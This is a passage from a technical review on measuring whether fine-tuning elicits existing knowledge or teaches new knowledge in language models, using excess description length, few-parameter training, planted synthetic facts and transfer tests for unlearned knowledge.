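| 0.5 bits of noise per example | 1,700 | 1,500 | 200 |
| The same noise, and the loss takes 300 examples to fall | 1,800 | 1,500 | 300 |

In the second row, the code length and the number of bits needed to encode the fresh examples both rise by 500, so the EDL does not change. This is an advantage over a raw loss curve, but it holds only if the noise does not change the speed of learning. Conflicting answers often also slow learning, as in the third row.

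Because EDL is measured against the loss actually reached, a low EDL can also mean that the training was poor and the model didn't learn most of the task. If better training could have brought the loss down to 0.6 bits, the surplus above that loss on the same 1,000 examples would be 600 bits, but the EDL would still be 200.

### Random labels, format and rare inputs

Donoway and colleagues use toy models, which are deliberately simple calculations, to work out what EDL counts as learning.

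When labels are drawn at random from eight equally likely options, each new training example takes 3 bits to encode, whatever the model has trained on before. Memorising the training labels doesn't help the model predict fresh examples, which also take 3 bits each, so the EDL is zero. Donoway and colleagues report that EDL also fell to near zero in experiments with randomly permuted labels.

The result holds only if the model stays suitably uncertain. The proof that EDL is never negative on average assumes that no training step raises the expected loss on fresh examples. A model that memorises for too long can break this assumption by becoming confident about the wrong labels. If it gives one label a probability of 0.93 and each of the other seven 0.01, and the favoured label is right one time in eight, fresh examples take about 5.8 bits each to encode. The EDL for 1,000 examples is then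 about −2,800. Researchers therefore have to stop training before the test loss starts to rise.

Format can temporarily raise the bits per example early on, an effect Donoway and colleagues call a transient. In the main text of their paper, EDL per example first falls and then rises when a model has to learn both a format and a capability, but in the appendix's derivation it rises from the start. Both descriptions can fit parts of the same curve. Suppose the format accounts for 2 bits of loss that disappear evenly over the first 20 examples, and the capability for 3 bits that disappear evenly over the first 1,000. One pass over the data then gives these bits per example:

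| Size of dataset | From format | From capability | EDL per example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.52 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 1.03 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| 500 | 0.04 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 1.50 | 1.52 |
| 2,000 | 0.01 | 0.75 | 0.76 |

As the dataset grows, the total number of bits rises, falls, rises again and then keeps falling. It falls between 20 and 100 examples and rises between 100 and 1,000, so a researcher who tested only one of these ranges would miss the reversal. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer tokens, which removes most of this effect.

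A rule that applies to few inputs adds little to EDL, however important it is. If it saves $\Delta$ bits per example on a share $\pi$ of the inputs, it improves the average loss by only $\pi\Delta$ bits. For example, learning to answer questions about one dangerous procedure might save 5 bits per question, but if those questions made up 1 percent of the data, the average loss would improve by 0.05 bits. A researcher worried about a rare ability should calculate EDL separately for the examples that require it.

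### Signatures of elicitation and teaching

Donoway and colleagues propose repeating the fine-tuning with datasets of different sizes and using EDL to tell elicitation from teaching. If the fine-tuning elicits an ability the model already has, EDL per example should fall steadily as the dataset grows, and total EDL should be small relative to the improvement. If it teaches a new ability, EDL per example may rise at first, and total EDL should be large.

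The reasoning about elicitation rests on a toy model in which the learner already knows several ways to do the task and must find out which one to use. A model could answer "What is 2 + 2?" with "4", "A simple addition problem" or "2 × 2". One example may be enough to show which kind of answer the dataset uses. If that example takes 3 bits to encode and every later answer then takes 3 fewer bits, the model has absorbed only 3 bits but saves 3,000 on the next 1,000 questions.

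For teaching, they use the coupon collector's problem, which asks how many random draws it takes to collect a full set of coupons. Suppose a task consists of $K$ separate concepts, each training example demonstrates one of them at random, and one demonstration lowers the loss on that concept by $\Delta$ bits. Then

$$\text{EDL per example}=\Delta\cdot\frac{1-e^{-u}-u\,e^{-u}}{u},$$

where $u=n/K$ is the number of training examples per concept.

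With 100 concepts worth 3 bits each, this gives 0.14 bits per example for a dataset of 10 examples, a peak of 0.89 for 179 and 0.30 for 1,000. With 10 examples, most test questions involve concepts the model has not seen, so little of what it learns carries over. By 179 examples, it has seen 83 percent of the concepts on average, and further examples mostly repeat them.

The signature can distinguish tasks that have the same loss curve. Suppose that in two tasks the first-epoch loss follows the 1,000-example curve, falling from 3 bits to 1 over 200 examples. In the first task, 20 epochs on the same 10 examples would have worked as well as 200 different examples. In the second, repeating those 10 doesn't help, and the model needs the other 190.

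| Size of dataset | EDL per example if repetition is enough | EDL per example if the model needs new examples |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.95 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| 200 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 500 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 1,000 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The two tasks have the same fitting speed in a run on 1,000 examples and the same EDL of 200 bits. They differ only on small datasets, where the model can reach its final test loss from 10 examples in one task but not in the other. Reaching that loss from so few examples is much closer to what researchers mean by elicitation than a fast first epoch is.

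The signatures still differ only in degree. In the coupon formula, the peak comes at about 1.8 examples per concept. If a task requires only one new concept, the peak comes before the second example, and any realistic series of datasets will show a steady fall. That concept could be a new rule simple enough to learn from one or two examples. A falling curve therefore indicates that there was little to learn relative to the smallest dataset, which could be because the model had prior knowledge or because the task was easy.

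Donoway and colleagues say that a companion paper found the two signatures in Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and TinyStories models on arithmetic and reasoning tasks. They also report that adapters can hold less information in elicitation than in teaching. For elicitation, adapters became worse than full fine-tuning once EDL exceeded roughly 0.01 to 0.1 bits per trained parameter, while for teaching the threshold was above 1 bit. A gap this large is odd, and Donoway and colleagues leave the theoretical explanation open. Another experiment is more convincing because the experimenters controlled what the model knew. When they taught a model a skill in advance, the signature changed from teaching to elicitation.

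They do not name the companion paper, but *Bits That Count*, published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, closely matches the description. It uses EDL to compare elicitation with teaching, estimates the capacity of adapters, and includes controlled experiments on prior knowledge. It reports that a few bits from a single example can unlock a large part of a model's maximum performance, while teaching takes orders of magnitude more information to reach comparable performance. Its tasks also include reading comprehension, science questions and instruction following.

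### Training a hundred parameters

Another way to limit the information is to limit the number of parameters that training can change. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (NeurIPS 2025) trained only randomly chosen parameters. Training 10 to 100 of them could recover up to half of the performance gap between the pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Recovering 95 percent of the gap took thousands to tens of thousands. As the number of trained parameters increased, recovery followed a logistic curve, rising slowly, then steeply, then leveling off. The pattern held across task formats, model families and model sizes, including for reasoning models.

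This is probably not the companion paper, although it asks the same question. Its abstract gives the number of trained parameters and doesn't mention EDL, the signatures or the experiments on pre-taught skills.

The result is stronger evidence of elicitation than fast fitting is, because the capacity of the update has a hard limit. At 32 bits each, 100 parameters can hold at most 3,200 bits, or 400 bytes, far less than the 151 kilobytes allowed in the program-length experiments on the superficial alignment hypothesis. An update that small can't teach a model arithmetic, so the model's ability with numbers afterwards must come mostly from pretraining. The parameters were chosen at random, so a better choice might need even fewer.

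However, 400 bytes is enough to teach a model a default answer. Suppose the answer to 75 percent of a set of yes-or-no questions is "yes". A pretrained model that guesses scores 50 percent, and the fully fine-tuned model scores 100 percent. A model that has learned only to say "yes" scores 75 percent, which closes half of the gap. A default answer can't explain 95 percent recovery on a task with varied answers, so the larger updates are better evidence against this explanation, although they also leave room for training to have added more. To interpret recovery by a very small update, a researcher needs to know how much of the gap a constant answer would close.

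### The same 200 bits from a surface cue

Suppose a model is trained on two sets of multiple-choice questions with eight options each. At first it cannot predict which option is labeled correct, so each answer takes 3 bits to encode. In one set, it learns to use its knowledge of the subject to narrow the options to two, which reduces this to 1 bit. In the other, the right answer is always one of the two longest options, and the model learns to choose between those without using the question. If both losses fall evenly over 200 examples, both code lengths are 1,200 bits and both EDLs are 200.

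None of the tests built into EDL rules out the cue. The cue holds for fresh examples from the same source, so subtracting the test loss doesn't remove it. It is also easy to learn, so EDL per example may fall as the dataset grows, just as it does in elicitation. Donoway and colleagues acknowledge that EDL is "agnostic to the mechanism" and say a high value may come from pattern matching or statistical regularities. They do not present EDL as a measure of knowledge or understanding.

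Randomly permuting the correct answers among the options wouldn't expose the cue either. It would break the answers' link with length as well as with the subject, so the EDL would fall to about zero in both sets. A researcher who subtracted the permuted run's EDL from the real run's would attribute all 200 bits to knowledge in both sets.

Changing the test set is more useful. If the researcher rewrites the options so that all eight have the same length, the model that uses its knowledge should still need about 1 bit per question. The model that relies on length will need at least 3 bits on average if the position of the right answer is random. The researcher has to suspect the cue before removing it, as with the name-swap test for facts. Altering the questions separates the cue from knowledge, and counting bits then measures how much of the improvement depended on the cue.

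### Dependence on the training run

Like fitting time, EDL depends on how the model learns. In the 1,000-example case, if a lower learning rate makes the loss take 400 examples to fall instead of 200, the code length rises to 1,400 bits and the EDL doubles to 400 bits, even though the model starts and ends at the same loss. Larger batches can have the same effect. If the first batch contains 200 examples, the program scores all of them at 3 bits each before the first update. Even if that update brings the loss down to 1 bit, the code length is $600+800=1{,}400$ bits and the EDL is again 400 bits.

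Donoway and colleagues prove that EDL depends on the training algorithm. They consider this desirable because some training procedures extract information from data more efficiently than others, and they advise keeping the algorithm fixed in comparisons. Fixing the algorithm works for comparing dataset sizes, but it doesn't make two tasks or two models fully comparable, because a learning rate that suits one may be too low for the other.

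The absolute number of bits may overstate how much information a model absorbed. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) compares prequential coding with requential coding, in which a teacher model that changes during training stays close to the student and guides it towards the target. The prequential estimate of the information in the trained model was typically several times larger than the requential one. Part of that difference may reflect an inefficient training route rather than absorbed information. In *Bits That Count*, elicitation and teaching differ by orders of magnitude, so an error of this size would matter little, but it could reverse a comparison between 200 and 300 bits.

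Random variation matters at this scale too. If the loss has a standard deviation of 1.5 bits across examples, and the examples are independent, the code length for 1,000 of them has a standard error of about 47 bits. Using a test set of 1,000 examples adds an error of the same size to the estimated code length for fresh examples, so the 95 percent interval around an EDL of 200 bits is about 130 bits either way. With only 100 test examples, the interval is about 310 bits either way, and the researcher couldn't tell whether the EDL was positive.

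### Tasks and single facts

EDL describes a whole task. It is also a sum over examples, where each example contributes its loss just before the model trains on it minus the average test loss, but these contributions are weak evidence of what the model knew. In the 1,000-example case, the first example contributes $3-1=2$ bits. If the same example had come 500th, it would have contributed nothing. Donoway and colleagues show that the expected total doesn't depend on the order, but the contribution of a given example does.

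Averaging over many runs in different orders would solve this problem, but it would take a lot of compute. Individual questions would still be measured wrongly, because the noise cancels only in the total across questions. In the set where half of the questions have two right answers, the test loss includes an average of 0.5 bits of noise per question. Each ambiguous question has 1 bit of noise, so it contributes 0.5 bits too much in every run, and each unambiguous question contributes 0.5 bits too little. An ambiguous question would therefore look like something the model had to learn, even if it already knew both answers.

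EDL is difficult to interpret for facts, even in large groups. Training on one person's birthplace provides almost no information about another's, so unrelated facts behave much like random labels. A model that memorised 1,000 birthplaces it had never seen would have an EDL near zero, apart from what it learned about the format and the most common cities. If a model already knew the birthplaces but needed training to express them, its test loss would fall and its EDL would be positive. If it already answered well before training, its EDL would again be near zero. A low EDL can therefore mean either that the model had never learned the facts or that it could already state them, and distinguishing the two requires the starting and final losses.

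One could instead subtract the final model's loss on the training examples from the code length. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* divides the code length this way, and *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) calls the difference regret. Regret counts memorised facts in full. If each of 1,000 examples has one of eight labels chosen at random, and the model memorises them all perfectly, regret is 3,000 bits, while the EDL is zero.

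For unrelated facts, regret roughly equals the total loss before training, because learning one fact helps little with the next and the final loss is close to zero. A long, rare surname that the model partly knew may take more bits than the name of a large country that it guessed. So answer length, common answers and clues in names affect the number of bits just as they affect the number of epochs.

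## What happens when the experimenter knows what the model knows?

Every correction so far, whether it counts epochs or bits, relies on an estimate of what the model knew beforehand. Researchers who plant the knowledge themselves don't need that estimate, because they know which facts the model was trained on. They can also give the planted facts the same surface properties as the facts they didn't plant.

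### Random assignment

Suppose a researcher invents 1,000 people, gives each a birthplace, and tosses a coin for each one. About half get biographies in a first round of training, and the rest are left out. The researcher then fine-tunes the model on questions about all 1,000 birthplaces and records when it fits each answer. The coin toss gives both halves, on average, the same mix of long and short answers, common and rare cities, and names that give clues. If the model fits the half with biographies faster by more than chance allows, the first round must be the cause. The researcher can also train a second model with the halves swapped, then compare how fast the same fact is fitted with and without a biography. Matching real facts with invented ones is a weaker control because it compares a familiar name with an unfamiliar one.

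This design also measures how often the model fits planted facts quickly and how often it fits the other facts quickly. The researcher can put these two rates into the earlier odds formula to calculate how often a judgement about one fact of this type is wrong.

The number of times a planted fact appears matters too. After hundreds of appearances, the model would answer correctly before fine-tuning, so sampling would be enough to show prior knowledge. A biography that appeared two or three times might leave a trace too weak for sampling to find, and fitting speed is worth measuring only if it can detect such traces.

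The experiments below each cover part of this design.

### Synthetic biographies

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained small language models from scratch only on invented biographies. The standard model had 44 million parameters, not counting its word vectors. Each person had a unique name and six attributes: birthdate, birthplace, university, major, company and location. A program wrote each biography by filling in one sentence template per attribute and shuffling the sentences. No attribute could be derived from another. The researchers tested the model on each person using templates that had not appeared in that person's training biographies, so it could not answer by reciting a memorised sentence.

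The experimenters had generated the data, so they could calculate the lowest loss possible without information about individuals. They call this the no-knowledge baseline, and it equals the entropy of the attribute values. With 200 equally common birthplaces, for example, it would be $\ln 200\approx5.3$ nats. A model that makes the same default prediction for everyone can't get below this loss, so a lower loss means the model has learned something about specific people.

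The models quickly reached the baseline, then plateaued before learning about individuals. The length of this plateau grew almost in proportion to the number of people. During the plateau, the attention layers, which pass information between words, learned to attend to the person's name when predicting an attribute. When the researchers gave a new model the attention patterns of a trained one, the plateau disappeared, although the new model still had to learn the facts. A general mechanism for recall can therefore speed up the learning of every fact. A randomly initialised control run lacks both this mechanism and the facts, so part of its delay comes from the missing mechanism.

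Zucchet and colleagues then fine-tuned trained models on new people. In the first few hundred steps, the models lost much of what they knew about the original people and learned very little about the new ones, whose facts they learned only with longer training. Fine-tuning on a subset of the original people caused no such loss. The same program had generated both groups, so answer length and format can't explain the difference.

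The models learned new facts slowly partly because they gave confident wrong answers about people they had not been trained on. Suppose a model gives a wrong city a probability of 0.9 and divides the rest equally among the other 199. The right city then starts at about 0.0005, compared with 0.005 in a model that gives all 200 cities equal probability. By the single-example formula with $\eta k=0.1$, the first model needs 86 steps and the second needs 63. The gap between known and new facts in one model can therefore overstate how much time the knowledge saved. However, when the researchers changed the training population at regular intervals, new people became easier to learn as training went on.

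### Damage to other facts

Another way to detect new facts may be to watch whether training on them makes the model forget facts outside the training set. Kaplan and colleagues did this in pretrained models. In their main experiment, they used the SliCK procedure to establish what a model already knew, rather than planting the knowledge themselves. They ran each question 20 times, with three randomly chosen solved examples in each run. They kept only HighlyKnown and Unknown facts, trained on 8,000 of each, and set aside other HighlyKnown facts for testing.

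In the first one to two epochs, Qwen 2.5-1.5B reached near-perfect accuracy on the Known training facts and a peak of 93 percent on the held-out facts. As it fitted the Unknown facts, its held-out accuracy fell by about 15 points. When the training set contained no Unknown facts, held-out accuracy stayed stable.

The early peak helps explain why the model fitted the Known examples so fast. At that point it could answer most of the held-out questions without having trained on them, so it evidently needed to learn little more than the question format to answer the Known training questions too.

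Kaplan and colleagues also restricted which parts of the model could change during training. Language models have attention layers and feed-forward layers, and earlier research locates much of their factual knowledge in the feed-forward layers. The table gives accuracy after training.

| Layers trained | Unknown training facts | Known training facts | Held-out known facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 94.6% | 99.0% | 78.0% |
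| Feed-forward only | 94.1% | 99.7% | 78.2% |
| Attention only | 1.0% | 94.6% | 93.1% |
| All, with no Unknown facts in training | – | 99.9% | 95.8% |

With only the attention layers trainable, the model fitted nearly all the Known facts and almost none of the Unknown ones. The researchers present this as a way to prevent damage, but it could also serve as a test of prior knowledge. In a set with equal numbers of both, 99 percent of the fitted facts would be Known, a much sharper separation than the number of epochs usually gives. However, sampling had already separated these two groups, and the comparison leaves out the MaybeKnown and WeaklyKnown facts, for which a better test would be most useful. The two groups may also differ in surface ease. Planted facts matched for surface ease could show whether the method works without that difference.

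Damage to other facts is a less reliable sign of new knowledge, because it depends on what the new facts are about. In a second experiment, Kaplan and colleagues paired invented places with real countries. Some places had names blended from real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random codes such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned all the new facts in both cases. With a million facts, the blended names lowered accuracy on held-out facts by 39 points from its peak, while the codes lowered it by at most 4 points at any scale. With 10,000 facts, replacing more of each name with code reduced the drop from 10.3 points to 7.2, then 3.8, and finally 2.1 for pure codes.

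The drop in held-out accuracy also depends on the training method. When the researchers penalised changes in the model's output probabilities, it learned the Unknown facts at a similar pace, but held-out accuracy fell by only about 2 points. Stable held-out accuracy therefore doesn't show that a model has learned nothing new.

### Teaching a skill in advance

Experimenters can also plant skills. Donoway and colleagues report that teaching a model a skill beforehand, such as multiplication written with an operator sign, reduced the information it later needed by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. They measured this with EDL, the number of bits about the task that a model absorbs from its training data.

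The result supports the claim that a model needs less information from later training when it already has the skill. Testing the converse, that needing less information implies an existing skill, requires a further comparison, because practising multiplication also makes a model familiar with long numbers and with answering in digits. A second model could practise the same expressions with shuffled answers, which would give it this familiarity without the skill. If it also needed much less information afterwards, the familiarity would explain part of the reduction.

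Donoway and colleagues state the result briefly and leave the details to their companion paper. The reduction is large enough that a modest contribution from format would not reverse it, but the range from 10 to 100 is too wide for us to estimate how much a model knew from a number of bits.

### Testing facts that training left out

A researcher can avoid relying on fitting speed by training the model on some facts and testing it on others. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed such a test for models that had gone through unlearning. They point out that relearning time lacks a reliable baseline. If a model recovers a fact in 50 steps, we can't tell whether that is fast enough to prove the fact was still there.

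The test uses a set of independent facts, so knowing all but one of them does not help anyone guess the last. The researchers make the model unlearn the whole set, randomly divide the set into two parts, T and V, and retrain the model on T. If its accuracy on V rises, the retraining can't have taught it those facts, so they must have remained in the weights.

They define removal as complete when the mutual information $I(U(\theta);Y)$ is zero, where $Y$ is the answer to a question, $\theta$ the original weights and $U(\theta)$ the weights after unlearning. For example, the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If it had been founded in 1949 and the model had learned that date, the weights after complete unlearning should not differ in any predictable way.

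Deeb and Roger applied three unlearning methods to Llama 3 8B. Gradient difference raises the loss on the unwanted facts while keeping it low on others. RMU disturbs the model's internal vectors when the prompt is about the unwanted subject. The third method trains the model on wrong answers. Each dataset had five parts of 157 questions, four in T and one in V. They unlearned the facts as plain text but retrained and tested with multiple-choice questions.

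Most of the supposedly deleted facts from pretraining, such as the years of historical events, were still in the weights. Retraining on T brought accuracy on V back to at least 88 percent of what the original model achieved after the same retraining. This held for all three methods, as long as unlearning had done little harm to the model's other knowledge.

Deeb and Roger also tested the method on planted facts, the birth years of people with random names. Training on T should not improve accuracy on V for a model that had never learned these birth years. Such a model's best accuracy on V was 31.2 percent, compared with the 25 percent expected from guessing among four options. They reported the highest score across six epochs and six learning rates. With a few hundred test answers, that selection could account for most of the difference.

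In another experiment, the researchers checked whether the test could find knowledge that was certainly there. They planted birthdays by training only the first half of the model's layers until the model answered 98 percent correctly. They then froze those layers and trained the second half to unlearn some of the birthdays. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell to 35 percent, although the layers that had learned them were unchanged. Retraining on T quickly raised it to 83 percent.

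The transfer test also works where relearning speed is misleading. Some methods deliberately make a model slow to fine-tune, so it may relearn slowly even if it still has the knowledge. With one such method, RepNoise, Deeb and Roger tried many training settings and recovered about the same accuracy as in the original model.

A low score on V doesn't prove that the facts are gone, since each one could be hidden in a different part of the model, where training on T wouldn't reach it. The test is also hard to apply to skills such as coding, which are difficult to divide into independent parts.

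For a single fact, however, transfer can give much stronger evidence than speed. If the answer is one of 10,000 equally likely arbitrary codes, a model that reliably recalls the fact is 10,000 times as likely to answer correctly without training on it as a model that guesses. With four options, it is only four times as likely. A researcher can test every fact this way by dividing the set into five parts and fine-tuning the original model five times, leaving out a different part each time.

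### Why untrained facts can improve

A higher score on untrained facts is good evidence only if the model can't guess the answers. Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on small sets of Unknown facts and then sorted all 21,036 questions in their dataset again. After the model was trained on only ten Unknown facts, 111 facts moved from Unknown to HighlyKnown, and at least 101 of these had not been in the training data.

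Some of the 111 cases may reflect real knowledge that the first test missed. The original model refused to answer about 15 percent of the questions, while the fine-tuned models almost never refused. In 21 percent of the 111 cases, the original model had refused and the fine-tuned model answered correctly.

In 27 percent of the cases, the correct answer was one the model had begun to give far too often. One such answer, the French town of Alençon, came up 9,393 times in runs with ten new facts. Some of the newly HighlyKnown facts may therefore match a default answer by chance. In the same run, 409 HighlyKnown facts became Unknown.

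Pletenev and colleagues also count a change as explained if the question belongs to the same broad subject area as a training fact or has the same answer. These matches are weaker evidence of a cause, particularly when there are hundreds of training facts and many questions will match one by coincidence. All these explanations together account for only 54 percent of the 111 changes.

In a transfer test, a researcher can discount a correct answer if the model also gives it to many unrelated questions. Deeb and Roger used multiple-choice questions, which largely prevented the model from refusing or giving the same answer to every question, but also made a correct guess much more likely.

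If T contains many new facts and training continues too long, the model may fail on V because of the kind of damage Kaplan and colleagues found. Testing after every epoch, as Deeb and Roger did, makes it possible to see performance on V peak before it declines.

### Facts a model can recall but not use

A model can also fit new facts quickly without being able to reason with them. In *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six Qwen and Llama models on biomedical and academic facts. Before fine-tuning, the models could answer at most about 6 percent of a sample of questions about these facts, so nearly all the facts were new to them.

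The training set might contain the facts that the gene IGFBP3 is expressed in the embryo and that the drug mecasermin targets IGFBP3. The test question would then be which drug targets the genes expressed in the embryo. After training, the models recalled 97 to 100 percent of the single facts but correctly answered only 5 to 18 percent of these two-step questions. They correctly answered 77 to 98 percent of questions about which item two facts had in common. The answers to those questions were usually ones they had already memorised.

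Dai and colleagues tested whether the missing information was in the model by copying its internal vector for the first item in the question from one layer to another. This makes what one layer contains available at a different stage of the calculation, without adding new information. The table gives accuracy on the biomedical facts.

| Model | Single facts | Two-step questions | With written reasoning | With a vector from an unrelated fact | With the model's own vector moved |
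|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 99.8% | 7.8% | 13.2% | 15.0% | 44.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 99.7% | 11.4% | 28.8% | 18.4% | 54.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.6% | 12.4% | 39.0% | 19.4% | 50.4% |

Moving the vector multiplied accuracy on two-step questions by 2.2 to 6.2 across all models and both subjects. These figures are upper limits, because the researchers used the layers that turned out to work best. An unrelated vector also helped a little, so part of the gain comes from disturbing the calculation. The rest of the gain supports their explanation that fine-tuning stores facts in early or late layers, while the model does its multi-step reasoning in the middle ones. When the researchers added a term to the training loss that pulled the middle layer's vector towards a later layer's, accuracy on two-step questions nearly doubled for two Qwen models and rose by about 20 percent for two Llama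 models.

The experiment is a counterexample to the rule that fast fitting implies prior knowledge, because the models took only a few epochs to memorise facts they had not known. In some runs, Dai and colleagues trained on each fact separately, so it did not compete with thousands of others. Full fine-tuning memorised facts much faster than LoRA, but it did not consistently make the models better or quicker at using them. The training method can therefore change how fast a model fits a fact without changing how well the model can use it afterwards.

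The experiment by Dai and colleagues can't confirm that a model reasons better with facts from pretraining, which is the assumption behind using two-step questions to test for older knowledge. When they moved the vectors, they left out questions that the original models could already answer, so they have no matching score for facts learned in pretraining.

### Are planted facts stored like natural ones?

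The main objection to planted knowledge is that a short, artificial round of training may store facts differently than pretraining on ordinary text does. A test that works on planted facts might then fail on facts learned in pretraining.

The strongest evidence for this comes from Deeb and Roger. Their test recovered at least 88 percent of the accuracy on pretrained facts but less than 35 percent on planted birthdays after two of the three unlearning methods. The lower figure includes correct guesses. If the original model scores 90 percent, guessing among four options alone gives a recovery rate of $25/90\approx28$ percent. These two methods apparently removed most of the planted birthdays but only hid the pretrained facts. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes fairly superficial changes that are easy to reverse.

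The datasets differ in more than their origin, which weakens the comparison. Retraining on the years of some historical events might help a model narrow down the years of others, whereas learning some random birthdays doesn't help it guess the rest. The researchers could rule out guessing for the birthdays by testing a model that had never learned them, but no comparable model lacks the historical facts. The planted birthdays also had a high recovery rate after RMU, so the difference does not appear with every unlearning method. All the evidence on planted facts in this comparison comes from one dataset.

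The way places are named in the planted facts also matters. In the experiment with invented places, the model's internal vectors for names like "Bergadena" had an average cosine similarity of 0.71 to those of real cities, compared with 0.45 for random codes. Facts about coded places are probably a poor substitute for facts about real places, although they are convenient because nobody can guess them.

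A model might also treat planted material as fiction. *Believe It or Not* (2025) trained a Llama model on synthetic documents that asserted invented facts. When asked, the original model rated most of these documents as highly synthetic, yet training on them still changed its beliefs. Recognising a text as artificial doesn't stop a model from learning its content, although this result doesn't establish that the model stores the content in the usual way.

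The synthetic biographies avoid part of the objection, since the models learned the facts in them during initial training. Zucchet and colleagues also cite earlier work in which small models trained on such biographies stored and used facts much as large language models do. But their models were never trained on ordinary text, where a fact may appear only a few times among millions of documents containing many other facts.

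The objection is most serious for numerical cut-offs. If planted facts are stored more superficially than natural facts, they may need fewer or more steps to bring out, so a cut-off such as "two epochs" might not carry over to natural facts. The objection is weaker against the finding that prior exposure can change how a model learns facts from the same source. Planting facts in many different wordings, mixed into ordinary pretraining text, would make the two kinds of knowledge more alike. But researchers would have to plan the experiment before pretraining begins, which few people outside the companies that build large models can do.
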